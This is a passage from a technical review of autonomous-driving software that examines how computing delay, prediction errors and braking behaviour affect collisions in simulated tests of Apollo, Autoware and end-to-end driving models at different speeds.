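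Liu and colleagues tried to shorten the slowest responses in Apollo 5.5 and Autoware 1.12.0, two stacks that were already a few years old in 2023. They kept the existing driving algorithms and mainly changed how the programs share time and data. When time runs short, the prediction program handles objects within 20 m first and passes them on immediately, and the planning program looks less far ahead. Programs do some of their work before all their input has arrived. Busy programs can also use idle processor time if this doesn't make other tasks late.

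| Computing time | Mean before | Mean after | Longest before | Longest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 74 ms | 52 ms | 203 ms | 124 ms |
| Autoware | 102 ms | 83 ms | 210 ms | 159 ms |

In 329 difficult simulated scenarios, these changes reduced crashes by about 93% for Apollo and 61% for Autoware. These reductions are large for a small gain in time. At 25 km/h, cutting 80 ms from Apollo's slowest response means the car travels only 0.55 m less before it reacts.

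This is probably because many of the scenarios were close to the limit of how fast the stacks could react. In one case Liu and colleagues analysed, the ego vehicle was travelling at 25 km/h when a road user emerged from a hidden position 3.9 m ahead. To avoid a collision, the stack had to respond within 160 ms. Before the changes, both stacks responded within that limit on average, but their slowest responses exceeded it. After the changes, even the slowest responses were within the limit, though only just for Autoware.

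Liu and colleagues picked these scenarios because they demand fast reactions, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary driving. In 8,000 scenarios with normal traffic, they checked only that the changes caused no additional crashes. Faster reactions may not explain the whole reduction, because more cautious driving could have prevented some of the crashes. The modified Apollo drove about 6% less efficiently in a separate test of journey times, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcuts can make driving more conservative.

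### Where newer stacks spend the time

A later study, *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025), looked for the slowest step in obstacle detection. It treated detection as a queue of sensor frames waiting for a program to process them. If frames arrive faster than the program can process them, the stack has to drop some.

In Apollo 7, detecting objects in camera images took 8 ms on average, and merging the results from different sensors took 4 ms. Detecting objects in three dimensions from lidar data took 116 ms. Apollo waits for the lidar result before it merges anything, so the faster camera detection doesn't speed up the overall process. At 116 ms per scan, the lidar detector can process 8.6 scans a second. The recorded data supplied 20 scans a second, and Apollo dropped 52.7% of them.

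Twenty scans a second is twice Apollo's usual rate, but the detector would also fall behind at ten. When Pham and colleagues simulated the queue with fewer than five objects in each scan, the detector could handle 10.5 scans a second, slightly more than arrived. Scans still piled up at times because some took longer to process than others. Autoware's 3D detection took 128 ms, slightly longer than Apollo's.

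This bottleneck can delay a reaction by more than one detection time. If a hazard appears just after Apollo's detector has started on a scan, the next scan may wait almost 116 ms and then take another 116 ms to process. At 120 km/h, the vehicle travels nearly 8 m in that time. The delay grows by roughly 0.8 ms for each detected object, so it is longer in crowded scenes.

Scheduling can still shorten delays. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports that, in a test on a simplified model of Autoware's programs, changing the order of execution cut the longest delay between lidar and collision check by 63%, to under 25 ms. However, no such fix covers the whole chain. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reviews timing research and concludes that no combination of existing methods can yet fully guarantee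 a stack's safety.

*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a production computer at the carmaker Sony Honda Mobility that takes 296 ms on average from camera shutter to plan, with an unusually small standard deviation of 15 ms. An earlier design merged sensor results every 100 ms, so a result that just missed one merge had to wait for the next. The new design merges results from the same camera exposure as soon as they are ready. Saito and colleagues measured this in stationary, predefined scenarios, and they expect more variation in busy traffic.

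End-to-end models now span a much wider range of reaction times. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes a model at the fast end, adapted from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, timed older end-to-end models and two newer kinds: vision-language-action models, which build on models trained with images and text, and world models, which learn to forecast how a scene will develop. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, avoid most of a world model's delay by running it on a second graphics processor while a smaller network plans from the latest images.

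| System | Typical delay | Distance at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted openpilot model (*Lao Siji*) | 42 ms | 0.7 m |
| Older end-to-end models (Huang and colleagues) | 63–85 ms | 1.1–1.4 m |
| World model on a second processor (Wang and colleagues) | 110 ms | 1.8 m |
| Production computer (Saito and colleagues) | 296 ms | 4.9 m |
| Autoware on a vehicle (He and Shi) | 522 ms | 8.7 m |
| Vision-language-action and world models (Huang and colleagues) | 485–4,067 ms | 8–68 m |

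Most of the figures for end-to-end models cover only computation time on powerful graphics processors, so the delay on a vehicle would be longer. The two models with the highest benchmark scores were too slow on Huang and colleagues' test vehicle, and neither completed a trip.

*(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports a reaction time of 277 ms for a student racing team's stack and 600–700 ms for typical human drivers. General-purpose AI models are far slower than either. In *DrivingBench* (2026), several of them drove a real Toyota Corolla, and their median time to issue a motion command ranged from 4.9 to 22.2 seconds.

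Delay can do more than lengthen the stopping distance. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff*, added delay to an end-to-end model in CARLA. With up to 100 ms of delay, the model collided in 0–25% of runs, depending on its version. With 200 ms, it collided in 83–100%. At 30 km/h, a car travels less than a metre in the extra 100 ms. A third of the runs had no other traffic or pedestrians, so some of the collisions must have been with fixed objects.

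Late commands probably made the steering unstable. But Weng and Yun also reduced the command rate as they increased the delay, so their test doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

Huang and colleagues gave a leading driving model less time for each decision than it needed, and it collided on 80–90% of routes. They point out that a late trajectory does less harm than a late steering command, because a controller can follow a slightly old trajectory while correcting for the vehicle's current position.

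These effects appear only if the simulated traffic keeps moving while the stack computes. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) simulates traffic this way and keeps the old commands in effect until new ones are ready.

### When the prediction is wrong

A stack can detect a car promptly and still brake late because it expects the car to stay in its lane. If the planner brakes only once the prediction changes, the error adds directly to the delay:

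effective delay = delay with a correct prediction + time until the stack corrects the prediction

In the cut-in described at the start, the ego vehicle is travelling at 40 km/h when a car 15 m ahead, doing 22 km/h, begins to move into its lane. With the reference driver's brakes, the ego vehicle must start braking within 2.4 seconds to avoid contact. If its stack takes 0.5 seconds to compute and its brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, the prediction can be wrong for up to 1.7 seconds without causing a crash.

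If the prediction stays wrong for 2 seconds, the brakes act after 2.7 seconds and the vehicles collide. A computer twice as fast would cut the delay to about 2.5 seconds, which is still too late. At 58 km/h, braking would have to start within 0.55 seconds. The original stack would then crash even with a perfect prediction, and the faster one would avoid a crash only if its prediction were wrong for no more than about 0.1 seconds.

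Faster hardware can shorten part of the correction time. Liu and colleagues note that a prediction program may need several frames before it changes its forecast, and those frames arrive sooner at a higher frame rate. But the other car also has to move far enough to reveal what it is doing. A car drifting sideways at 1 m/s takes 0.3 seconds to move 30 cm, however many images the stack processes in that time. A faster computer will also still predict the wrong path if the prediction method is unsuitable for the manoeuvre, as in the U-turn crashes that Tran and colleagues traced to Autoware's predictions.

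*Zhuyi* offers some evidence of how much prediction matters. Hsiao and colleagues calculated the tolerable delay in a cut-in twice, first from the recorded movements of all vehicles and then from what the stack perceived and predicted during the drive. The results differed mainly because of the predictions. Errors in the stack's estimates of the vehicles' current positions and speeds contributed little.

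A prediction error can't always be treated as a delay, because a bad prediction can also make the stack brake for no reason or steer the wrong way. A good prediction can let the stack brake before a manoeuvre is obvious, and so earlier than a stack that only reacts. The planner can also slow down for a dangerous path before it becomes the most likely one, though this causes more unnecessary braking. Faster hardware can help indirectly by allowing a larger and more accurate prediction model.

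Delay can cause bad predictions. In a simulated lane change, Pham and colleagues added four vehicles in the next lane, and the share of lidar frames that Autoware took more than 100 ms to process rose from 13.8% to 23%. Autoware dropped more frames, and its tracking program marked some vehicles as gone. When they reappeared, it treated them as new objects with no movement history, which led to poor predictions and constant replanning. The ego vehicle stopped and never completed the lane change, even when it was safe.

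## What happened when Autoware was tested at rising speeds?

Researchers at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST) tested Autoware in two series of simulated emergencies and compared it with the reference driver. Autoware crashed in cases where the reference driver would have avoided a crash. In one kind of U-turn, it crashed more often as its speed rose, but the link with speed was less regular in the other results.

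The other car travelled in the same direction as the ego vehicle in the first series, published in 2025, and in the opposite direction in the second, from 2026.

### Cars travelling in the same direction

Tran, Tomita and Aoki (2025), in *Autoware Safety Analysis in cutin, cutout, and deceleration scenarios*, tested three manoeuvres from the Japanese carmakers' safety framework: a cut-in, a cut-out (the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stopped vehicle), and hard braking by the car ahead. They used the July 2024 release of Autoware in an extended version of AWSIM-Labs, because the original simulator could not make scripted vehicles change lanes or speed on command.

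*A Runtime Verification Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes the researchers' tools. A scripting language sets the paths of the other vehicles and the ego vehicle's start, destination and maximum speed. A recorder saves the true positions of all vehicles and Autoware's internal results, such as its planned trajectory. A third program checks the record against safety rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen. With both kinds of data, the researchers could look for the step in the stack where a crash began.

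They describe three of the collisions in detail:

| Manoeuvre | Ego speed | Other car's speed | Distance at the start | Sensors in use when Autoware crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in, moving sideways at 1.6 m/s | 30 km/h | 10 km/h | 11 m | Lidar alone; camera and lidar |
| Cut-out, moving sideways at 1.6 m/s | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 46 m to the stopped vehicle | Lidar alone; camera and lidar |
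| Car ahead brakes to a stop at 9.8 m/s² | 20 km/h | 20 km/h | 11 m | Camera and lidar |

According to the stopping-distance formula, the reference driver in the cut-in would need about 11 m to slow to the other car's speed, which is almost exactly the gap. In the cut-out, the driver would stop within about 36 m, with 10 m left over. The cut-out crash is therefore stronger evidence against the software, because a small difference in timing could have changed the result of the cut-in.

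The test set-up may have made the cut-out harder than it would be on a road. Autoware usually stayed further behind the car ahead than the two seconds the scenario called for, so the researchers got the right distance by making the stopped vehicle appear at the moment the cut-out began. Autoware could not detect it earlier, and a stack may need several detections before it responds to a new object. At 50 km/h, though, the reference driver's spare 10 m equals 0.7 seconds of travel, which is longer than a few extra lidar scans would take.

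The three crashes happened at different speeds and involved different manoeuvres, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of speed. Across the whole series, Tran, Tomita and Aoki found that Autoware failed mainly at high speed and when the other car moved sideways quickly.

JAIST's press release *New Verification Framework Uncovers Safety Lapses in Self-Driving System Autoware* gives wrong predictions as one significant reason. Autoware often predicted slow, gradual lane changes, so it braked late when a car cut in quickly. Suppose a car has to move 1.5 m sideways to enter the ego vehicle's path. This takes 0.9 seconds at 1.6 m/s, but would take 3 seconds at 0.5 m/s. A planner that relies on the slower prediction has two seconds less than it allowed for. At 30 km/h, the ego vehicle covers 17 m in that time.

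Autoware generally did better with lidar alone than with camera and lidar together. The researchers suggest that errors in the camera's machine-learning object detection disrupt the program that merges the two sensors' results. The braking example is consistent with this explanation, since it ended in a crash only when both sensors were used. That crash happened at 20 km/h, so Autoware can fail even at low speed.

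The speeds given for these tests are the speeds Autoware was set to reach. *From Simulation to Verification* (2026), a later paper by the same group, explains that the original scripting language could start a manoeuvre at a given time or distance, but not when the ego vehicle reached a given speed. If Autoware was still below its set speed when the other car moved, the test was easier than it would have been at that speed.

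### Keeping every hazard just avoidable

Tran and colleagues (2026) chose two manoeuvres by oncoming cars because a stack has little time to distinguish them from ordinary passing traffic. In the first, the oncoming car makes a U-turn across the ego vehicle's side of the road. In the second, it swerves out of its lane around an obstacle and then returns.

Tran and colleagues first had to work out which of these events a careful driver could get through without crashing. The Japanese framework lists both manoeuvres but does not specify how the other car moves, so they wrote their own formulas. The U-turning car keeps a constant speed and holds its steering wheel at full lock. The swerving car follows four points that take it out of its lane, alongside the obstacle and back. It moves sideways at an average of 1.0, 1.2 or 1.4 m/s, which the framework gives as the most common values.

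The reference driver then takes the place of the stack. It detects a U-turn when any corner of the other car crosses into a lane on the ego vehicle's side of the road, even if the ego vehicle is in a different lane. It detects a swerve when the other car enters the ego vehicle's own lane. In both cases, it brakes after the usual delay. A program moves both cars, modelled as rectangles, forward in small time steps and checks whether they touch.

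For the U-turns, Tran and colleagues repeated this calculation for ego speeds from 14 to 50 km/h and trigger distances from 9 to 50 m. The results map the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions. They tested the stacks only in scenarios just on the avoidable side of that boundary.

The trigger distance therefore had to grow with speed. For a slow swerve by a car travelling at 10 km/h, it was 18 m with the ego vehicle at 14 km/h, 23 m at 20 km/h, 31 m at 30 km/h and 39 m at 40 km/h. At these distances, a careful driver with good brakes could avoid a crash at every speed, so stopping distance alone cannot explain a rise in collisions.

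These distances also gave Autoware nearly the same time at each speed. Dividing the trigger distance by the combined speed of the two cars gives the time until they would draw level if neither slowed down. In the example above, this is 2.7 seconds at 14 km/h and 2.8 seconds at the three higher speeds. The time can stay the same because the ego vehicle doesn't have to stop for a swerving car, only arrive after it has moved back.

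Tran and colleagues set the distances in whole metres, so the tests are not perfectly matched across speeds. One extra metre adds 0.15 seconds when the cars approach each other at a combined 24 km/h, but only 0.07 seconds at 50 km/h. Some of the low-speed tests may therefore have been slightly easier, and such small differences can matter in scenarios so close to the boundary.

### U-turns from 20 to 40 km/h

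Tran and colleagues ran each scenario three times with Autoware 0.41.2. They tested the U-turns with the ego vehicle in the inner lane, next to the oncoming traffic, and again with it in the outer lane. The other car travelled at 10 or 15 km/h.

Autoware crashed in only one of the four combinations, with the ego vehicle in the outer lane and the other car at 10 km/h:

| Ego speed | Trigger distance | Collisions | Lowest time to collision in the other runs |
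|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 17 m | 0 of 3 | 0.51–0.91 s |
| 25 km/h | 21 m | 1 of 3 | 0.29–0.32 s |
| 30 km/h | 25 m | 3 of 3 | – |
| 35 km/h | 30 m | 2 of 3 | 0.31 s |
| 40 km/h | 35 m | 3 of 3 | – |

Autoware never crashed at 20 km/h but crashed in eight of nine runs at 30 km/h or above, the clearest sign of a failure threshold in either study. Near misses were also closer at 25 km/h than at 20 km/h, before crashes became the usual result. With three runs at each speed, the drop from three collisions to two at 35 km/h could easily be chance.

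In the other three combinations, Autoware had no collisions in 45 runs, and higher speed did not make its near misses closer. With the ego vehicle in the inner lane and the other car at 10 km/h, its lowest time to collision was about 0.9 seconds at 20 km/h and between 1.2 and 1.3 seconds at 40 km/h. Autoware's failures therefore depended on something about the outer lane and the slower car as well as on speed.

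Tran and colleagues suggest that stacks in the outer lane may give less weight to the oncoming car because it is further to the side and seems less of a threat. A related explanation may be that the turning car reaches the outer lane later. In their formula, the middle of the car's front axle follows a circle with a radius of 5 m. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide, that point enters the inner lane about 0.9 seconds after a car at 10 km/h starts to turn, and the outer lane after about 2.2 seconds. At 15 km/h, the times are 0.6 and 1.5 seconds.

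At a steady speed, the ego vehicle would reach the place where the turn began after roughly three seconds. A stack that waited until the other car was in its own lane would have at most the following warning:

| Ego vehicle's lane | U-turning car's speed | Longest possible warning | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | 10 km/h | 2.1–2.3 s | 0 of 15 |
| Inner | 15 km/h | 1.9–2.1 s | 0 of 15 |
| Outer | 15 km/h | 1.2–1.3 s | 0 of 15 |
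| Outer | 10 km/h | 0.8–0.9 s | 9 of 15 |

All the collisions happened in the combination that gives the least warning. In that combination, a stack has to predict that the other car will keep turning while that car is still in another lane. The reference driver reacts earlier, as soon as the car crosses the centre of the road.

A fixed warning time also explains why speed would matter. The ego vehicle's remaining distance is its speed times the warning time, so it grows more slowly with speed than the braking distance does. With a warning of 0.8 seconds, the reference driver's brakes and no reaction delay, a vehicle could stop within the remaining distance from 25 km/h but not from 30 km/h. The close match with Autoware's results is partly luck, since a real stack has some delay and the lane width is an assumption. But any stack that recognizes the turn too late should have such a speed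 threshold, even when the trigger distance grows enough for a careful driver.

### A prediction that came right too late

Recordings of one crash show directly that Autoware was late to recognize another car's U-turn. The ego vehicle was travelling at 35 km/h and the other car at 10 km/h. Autoware had detected the car, but 1.7 seconds before the impact it predicted that the car would move diagonally across several lanes and off the road. It did not predict a U-turn until 0.7 seconds before the impact.

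If the ego vehicle was still travelling at 35 km/h when the prediction changed, it was about 7 m from the point of impact. Even if its brakes had begun to act at that instant, with braking building up at the reference driver's rate, it would have needed 9 m to stop. One second earlier, it was 16.5 m away. A correct prediction at that point would have left nearly 0.8 seconds for the stack to plan and the brakes to respond.

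Tran and colleagues found similar errors in other crashes. Autoware usually placed the oncoming car fairly accurately, but it underestimated the car's speed and size until the ego vehicle was very close. The shape it perceived did not look like a whole car until the last one or two seconds. In the 2025 study, by contrast, the cars were travelling in the same direction, and Autoware could at least predict their general direction of movement.

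This may add to the effect of speed. In the avoidable scenarios, a faster ego vehicle starts further from the other car, where the lidar returns fewer points from it. If Autoware needs to be within, say, 15 m to recognize the car's shape, it has 1.8 seconds before impact when the two cars approach at a combined 30 km/h, but only 1.1 seconds at 50 km/h. The study did not test this explanation by measuring recognition at different distances.

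### Swerves from 14 to 40 km/h

Autoware crashed far more often when the oncoming car swerved. Each row below covers six scenarios, which combine two speeds of the oncoming car with three sideways speeds.

| Ego speed | Other car at 10 km/h | Other car at 15 km/h | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 km/h | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 5 of 18 |
| 20 km/h | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 14 of 18 |
| 30 km/h | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 18 |
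| 40 km/h | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 16 of 18 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that Autoware performed worse as its speed rose. The totals at 14 and 40 km/h support this, but most of the increase occurs between 14 and 20 km/h, and the totals show no steady trend from 20 km/h upwards.

The dip at 30 km/h comes entirely from the nine runs with the slower oncoming car, the near misses mentioned earlier. Their lowest times to collision were between 0.01 and 0.17 seconds. At a combined speed of 40 km/h, that is a gap of about 11 cm to just under 2 m, so these runs were closer to crashes than to safe drives. If Autoware had reached the same point a fraction of a second earlier, all 18 runs at 30 km/h could have ended in a crash.

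It is harder to explain why Autoware avoided a collision in all nine of these runs. It didn't have noticeably more time than in the same swerves at 20 or 40 km/h. Repeating a scenario also added little information, because all three runs ended the same way in 20 of the 24 swerve scenarios. The dip therefore comes from just three scenarios in which Autoware narrowly avoided a collision, and a small, repeatable difference in timing could account for it.

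The low collision total at 14 km/h needs similar caution. In five of the six scenarios at that speed, Autoware had up to 0.18 seconds longer before the cars would have drawn level than in the corresponding scenario at 20 km/h. In the sixth, it had slightly less time and crashed in all three runs. Its near misses at 14 km/h were by 0.07 to 0.37 seconds, so the extra time may have prevented some collisions. The rise in collisions between 14 and 20 km/h is probably too large for the extra time alone to explain, particularly with the faster oncoming car, where collisions rose from two of nine runs to all nine.

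With the faster car, Autoware crashed in every run at 20 km/h, so this test could not have shown it doing any worse at 30 or 40 km/h. Testing whether 40 km/h is worse than 20 would require milder swerves, further from the boundary.

The other car's sideways speed also had a strong effect. Autoware crashed in 20 of 24 runs at 1.0 m/s, 13 of 24 at 1.2 m/s and 11 of 24 at 1.4 m/s. Tran and colleagues explain that a car that swerves faster also returns to its own lane sooner. The 2025 result for cut-ins was the opposite, with faster sideways movement causing more trouble. A car that cuts in stays in the ego vehicle's lane, so moving faster only gives the ego vehicle less warning.

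### Emergency braking with a safety shield

Tran and colleagues then added a safety shield to Autoware and repeated the scenarios in which the original had crashed, along with the rest of the swerves and outer-lane U-turns. The shield uses each object Autoware has detected and each control command to estimate the lowest time to collision, and triggers emergency braking if that time is below 2 seconds.

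The shielded Autoware had no collisions in 30 outer-lane U-turn runs, compared with 9 for the original. In the swerves, the number fell from 44 of 72 to 3 of 72:

| Ego speed | Collisions without the shield | Collisions with the shield | Median lowest time to collision with the shield, excluding collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 km/h | 5 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0.9 s |
| 20 km/h | 14 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0.8 s |
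| 30 km/h | 9 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 0.3 s |
| 40 km/h | 16 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 0.2 s |

The shield used Autoware's own detections and the same simulated car. Autoware had therefore usually detected the other car early enough, and the simulated car could brake hard enough, to prevent a crash. The main fault must lie in what the stack did between detection and braking.

Autoware may have braked too late because it predicted the wrong path, or too gently once it responded. The shield corrects both problems, so its success doesn't show which one was responsible. The recordings support the first explanation, at least for the U-turn in which the prediction changed 0.7 seconds before impact.

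Tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that gentle braking can contribute to collisions. In the cut-ins of their 2026 assessment, Autoware avoided a collision in every run but hardly varied its braking with the danger. Its average deceleration stayed between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s², although the deceleration required ranged from 0.11 to 4.88 m/s². In a failed test from their 2025 assessment, it did not brake until it was very close to a pedestrian or cyclist, and its deceleration then peaked at only 2.5 m/s².

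Gentle braking would also produce more failures at higher speed when the vehicle has to stop. A stack that reacts in half a second but brakes at only 3 m/s² would stop from 20 km/h in 8 m, while the reference driver needs 10 m. From 40 km/h, the stack would need 26 m and the reference driver only 24 m. Where the reference driver could just avoid a crash, this stack would pass at 20 km/h and crash at 40 km/h. The crash would still count against the software, because the car can brake harder than the stack does.

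All three remaining collisions happened with the oncoming car at 15 km/h, one with the ego vehicle at 30 km/h and two at 40 km/h. In each of those scenarios, the shielded Autoware avoided a crash in the other two runs, so the collisions were avoidable. The effect of speed is more consistent in the margins, which were narrower at 30 and 40 km/h, than in the crash counts. A threshold fixed in seconds probably contributes to the narrower margins. Going from 20 to 40 km/h doubles the distance traveled in two seconds, from 11 m to 22 m, but quadruples the braking distance. Autoware's underestimates of the other car's speed could also make the shield act late.

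Every test contained a dangerous manoeuvre, so the results don't show how often the shield would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. A longer threshold might prevent the last three collisions, but it would probably cause more false alarms.

### Six learned programs at 14 km/h

Tran and colleagues put six end-to-end programs, published between 2021 and 2023, through the same manoeuvres in CARLA. They ran all six, as well as Autoware, at 14 km/h because the six programs had low top speeds.

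None of the programs crashed when the ego vehicle was in the inner lane during a U-turn. The other results were much worse:

| Program | Collisions in outer-lane U-turns | Collisions in swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 0 of 6 | 5 of 18 |
| InterFuser | 6 of 6 | 17 of 18 |
| Learning from All Vehicles (LAV) | 6 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| TransFuser | 1 of 6 | 18 of 18 |
| Latent TransFuser | 6 of 6 | 18 of 18 |
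| Late Fusion | 6 of 6 | 18 of 18 |
| Geometric Fusion | 6 of 6 | 18 of 18 |

The reference driver needs only about 2 m to stop from 14 km/h once the brakes begin to act, so a lack of braking distance can hardly explain this many crashes. The programs must have responded late, weakly or not at all. Like Autoware at higher speeds, most of them did well when the turning car soon entered their lane and badly when they had to anticipate it.

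Autoware and the six programs were tested on the same set of scenarios but under different conditions, which weakens the comparison. Autoware drove in AWSIM-Labs and the six programs drove in CARLA, with different simulated sensors and vehicles. The six programs also needed the researchers to supply points along the route, whereas Autoware planned its own route. These differences could explain some of the difference in collisions. Autoware's results also depend on a single simulator, since it never ran in CARLA.

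Each of the six stacks drove at only one speed, so the tests don't show how they respond to rising speed. The tests do show that a low speed doesn't guarantee safety and that a stack's rank can depend on the manoeuvre. LAV avoided every swerving car, with more time to spare than Autoware had, but hit the U-turning car in all six outer-lane runs.

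## Do other simulation studies find more collisions at higher speed?

Other simulation studies give mixed evidence. Stacks collided often at speeds as low as 13 to 18 km/h, and the manoeuvre usually mattered more than the speed. Some studies link faster driving with smaller safety margins or lower scores, but their designs don't rule out other explanations.

### Joining and crossing traffic

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested Apollo, Autoware and the driving programs built into two simulators, CARLA and LGSVL. In the central tests, the ego vehicle has to join or cross a road where other traffic has priority. One vehicle approaches the place where the paths meet, and another is just past that place on the ego vehicle's route. The stack must decide whether to wait or go, and if it goes, it must still have room to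 stop behind the vehicle ahead. The ego vehicle entered the tests at speeds from 0 to 20 m/s (72 km/h).

Every test began from positions and speeds that allowed at least one safe response, so a collision at any entry speed is a failure of the stack. Li and colleagues found serious defects in all four stacks, including accidents, software failures and traffic violations. They attribute the accidents mainly to the stacks overestimating what the vehicle could do when switching from a cautious approach to crossing.

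That error can cause a crash at either end of the speed range. Suppose the ego vehicle must travel 10 m to clear the path of a car approaching at 50 km/h, and accelerates at 2 m/s². From a standstill, this takes 3.2 seconds, during which the other car covers 44 m. If the ego vehicle starts at 18 km/h, it takes 1.5 seconds and the other car covers 21 m. At 54 km/h, it takes 0.6 seconds.

However, waiting becomes harder as speed rises, because the reference driver needs 9 m to stop from 18 km/h and 36 m from 54 km/h. A stack that overestimates its acceleration is therefore most at risk when starting from a standstill, while one that overestimates its braking is most at risk at high speed. A stack with both faults could have the fewest collisions at a speed in between, so collisions in a merging test don't necessarily rise steadily with speed.

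A follow-up by Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, applied the same method to InterFuser, MILE, TransFuser and LMDrive. All four had accidents, committed traffic violations, and left the road or departed from their planned route. Speed can't fully explain such failures, since InterFuser and TransFuser also hit the swerving car in nearly every Japanese test at 14 km/h.

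The follow-up also ran the four programs through the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark that scores driving over long routes. Li and colleagues found that the Leaderboard doesn't separate accidents a program could have avoided from unavoidable ones. A lower score on a faster route is weak evidence of worse software, because the route may contain more unavoidable accidents.

### Frequent collisions at 18 km/h

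The University of Michigan's assessments show most clearly that a stack can have a high collision rate without driving fast. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, a version of Autoware, on 14 driving tasks. They ran 783 test cases three times each and counted a task as failed if the stack had even one collision. It passed six tasks. The 2025 version of the paper gives six passes in its abstract but eight in its introduction.

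The speeds below are those at which Autoware drove each stretch of road when it was empty.

| Task | Speed | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a cut-in | 30 km/h | 0 of 108 |
| Follow a car | 30 km/h | 0 of 120 |
| Respond to a car drifting over from the next lane | 30 km/h | 0 of 108 |
| Respond to a stopped car partly blocking the lane | 30 km/h | 0 of 252 |
| Respond to an oncoming car entering the lane | 30 km/h | 109 of 153 |
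| Respond to a car turning left across the path | 18 km/h | 165 of 297 |
| Respond to a car turning right into the path | 18 km/h | 6 of 216 |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 18 km/h | 78 of 99 |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 18 km/h | 0 of 150 |
| Join a roundabout | 18 km/h | 8 of 120 |
| Respond to a traffic light | 18 km/h | 0 of 120 |
| Respond to a car joining a roundabout | 16 km/h | 102 of 222 |
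| Turn left across traffic | 13 km/h | 7 of 273 |
| Turn right | 13 km/h | 36 of 111 |

Autoware collided in 15% of runs at 30 km/h and in 25% at the lower speeds. The slower tasks took place at junctions, roundabouts and pedestrian crossings, and all the collisions at 30 km/h came from a single task. The manoeuvre affected the collision rate so much that comparing tasks can't isolate the effect of speed.

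In the test with a left-turning car, the ego vehicle was travelling at 18 km/h at the start of every run except one, in which it was stationary. In 102 of the 165 collisions, the other car began to turn when the ego vehicle was still 9.3 to 19.3 m from the area where their paths crossed. In 79 of these runs, Autoware kept its speed for a median of 2.3 seconds and then braked with a median deceleration of only 0.4 m/s². In the other 23, it never braked.

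The reference driver could stop from 18 km/h in 8.8 m after recognizing the turn, which is less than the shortest distance in these 102 runs. A careful driver who recognized the turn at once could therefore have avoided a collision in all of them by braking. Late detection can't have caused the collisions either, because Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of other road users.

The other 63 collisions are weaker evidence. In these runs, the car began its turn when the ego vehicle was at most 1.3 m from the crossing area or had already entered it. Even if the ego vehicle braked immediately at 7 m/s², about the hardest that Liu and colleagues allow, it would need 1.8 m to stop. They count a turning case as feasible if the ego vehicle could avoid the collision by braking or accelerating, so here it probably had to speed up and clear the area first. The Japanese reference driver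 only brakes, and would probably have crashed too. Without these 63 runs, the collision rate falls from 56% to 44%, which is still very high for a vehicle at 18 km/h.

In the runs without a collision, Autoware was already braking when the other car began to turn. Its median speed at that moment was 17 km/h, compared with 18 km/h in the late-braking collisions. The difference was a sign of this earlier braking, so a tester who plotted collisions against speed could wrongly conclude that one extra kilometre per hour was dangerous.

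The task with an oncoming car, at 30 km/h, resembles the swerves in the Japanese study. Autoware never steered away in its 153 runs, and it slowed by more than 1 m/s before impact in only 47 of the 109 collisions. Liu and colleagues graded these cases by the time available to change lanes, which assumes that the stack can swerve as well as brake.

Slowing down does not always prevent a collision. In 34 of the 36 collisions in the right-turn task, Autoware had already stopped before impact, but it had braked too late to stay out of the other car's way.

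The results also show that passing a hard test doesn't guarantee passing an easier one. Li and colleagues argue that testers can concentrate on the most critical cases because success there implies success in less critical ones. This holds for a stack that responds consistently to danger. In the left-turn task, however, Autoware collided in 39 of the 96 runs that Liu and colleagues rated low-risk and avoided a collision in 48 of the 123 they rated high-risk. With such a stack, a safe run at 60 km/h would be little evidence that it could handle the same hazard at 30 km/h.

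Liu and colleagues also drove Autoware around a simulated town for about 3,500 laps. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The laps included junctions, roundabouts and an urban main road, but the overall rate does not separate the effect of speed from the effects of changing traffic and road layout.

### Smaller margins above 30 km/h

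In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) report a more direct link with speed. They used a language model to turn written descriptions of hazards into simulation code, then ran CARLA's built-in driving program through 1,024 tests. The ego vehicle drove at 20 to 50 km/h, in steps of 5 km/h. It collided in 127 tests, or 12.4%. The rate was 17.4% in tests with pedestrians and cyclists and 7.4% in tests with other vehicles.

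Above 30 km/h, the vehicle consistently came closer to other road users and had lower times to collision. Chandra Shekar and Arab conclude that collisions become more likely at these speeds. They do not report how many collisions happened at each speed, so we can't tell from the 12.4% whether the collision rate rose with speed, or by how much.

Time to collision may have fallen simply because a faster vehicle closes the same gap sooner, even if the software responds equally well.

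The design also makes some collisions unavoidable at higher speeds. Chandra Shekar and Arab chose the starting distance from the same nine values, between 10 and 50 m, whatever the speed. At 20 km/h, the reference driver could stop in time for a stationary obstacle at all nine distances, but at 30 km/h this fell to seven and at 50 km/h to four. A moving pedestrian may clear the road before the vehicle arrives, so these figures don't give the share of avoidable tests. Even so, a driver who performed equally well at every speed would probably have more collisions at 50 km/h.

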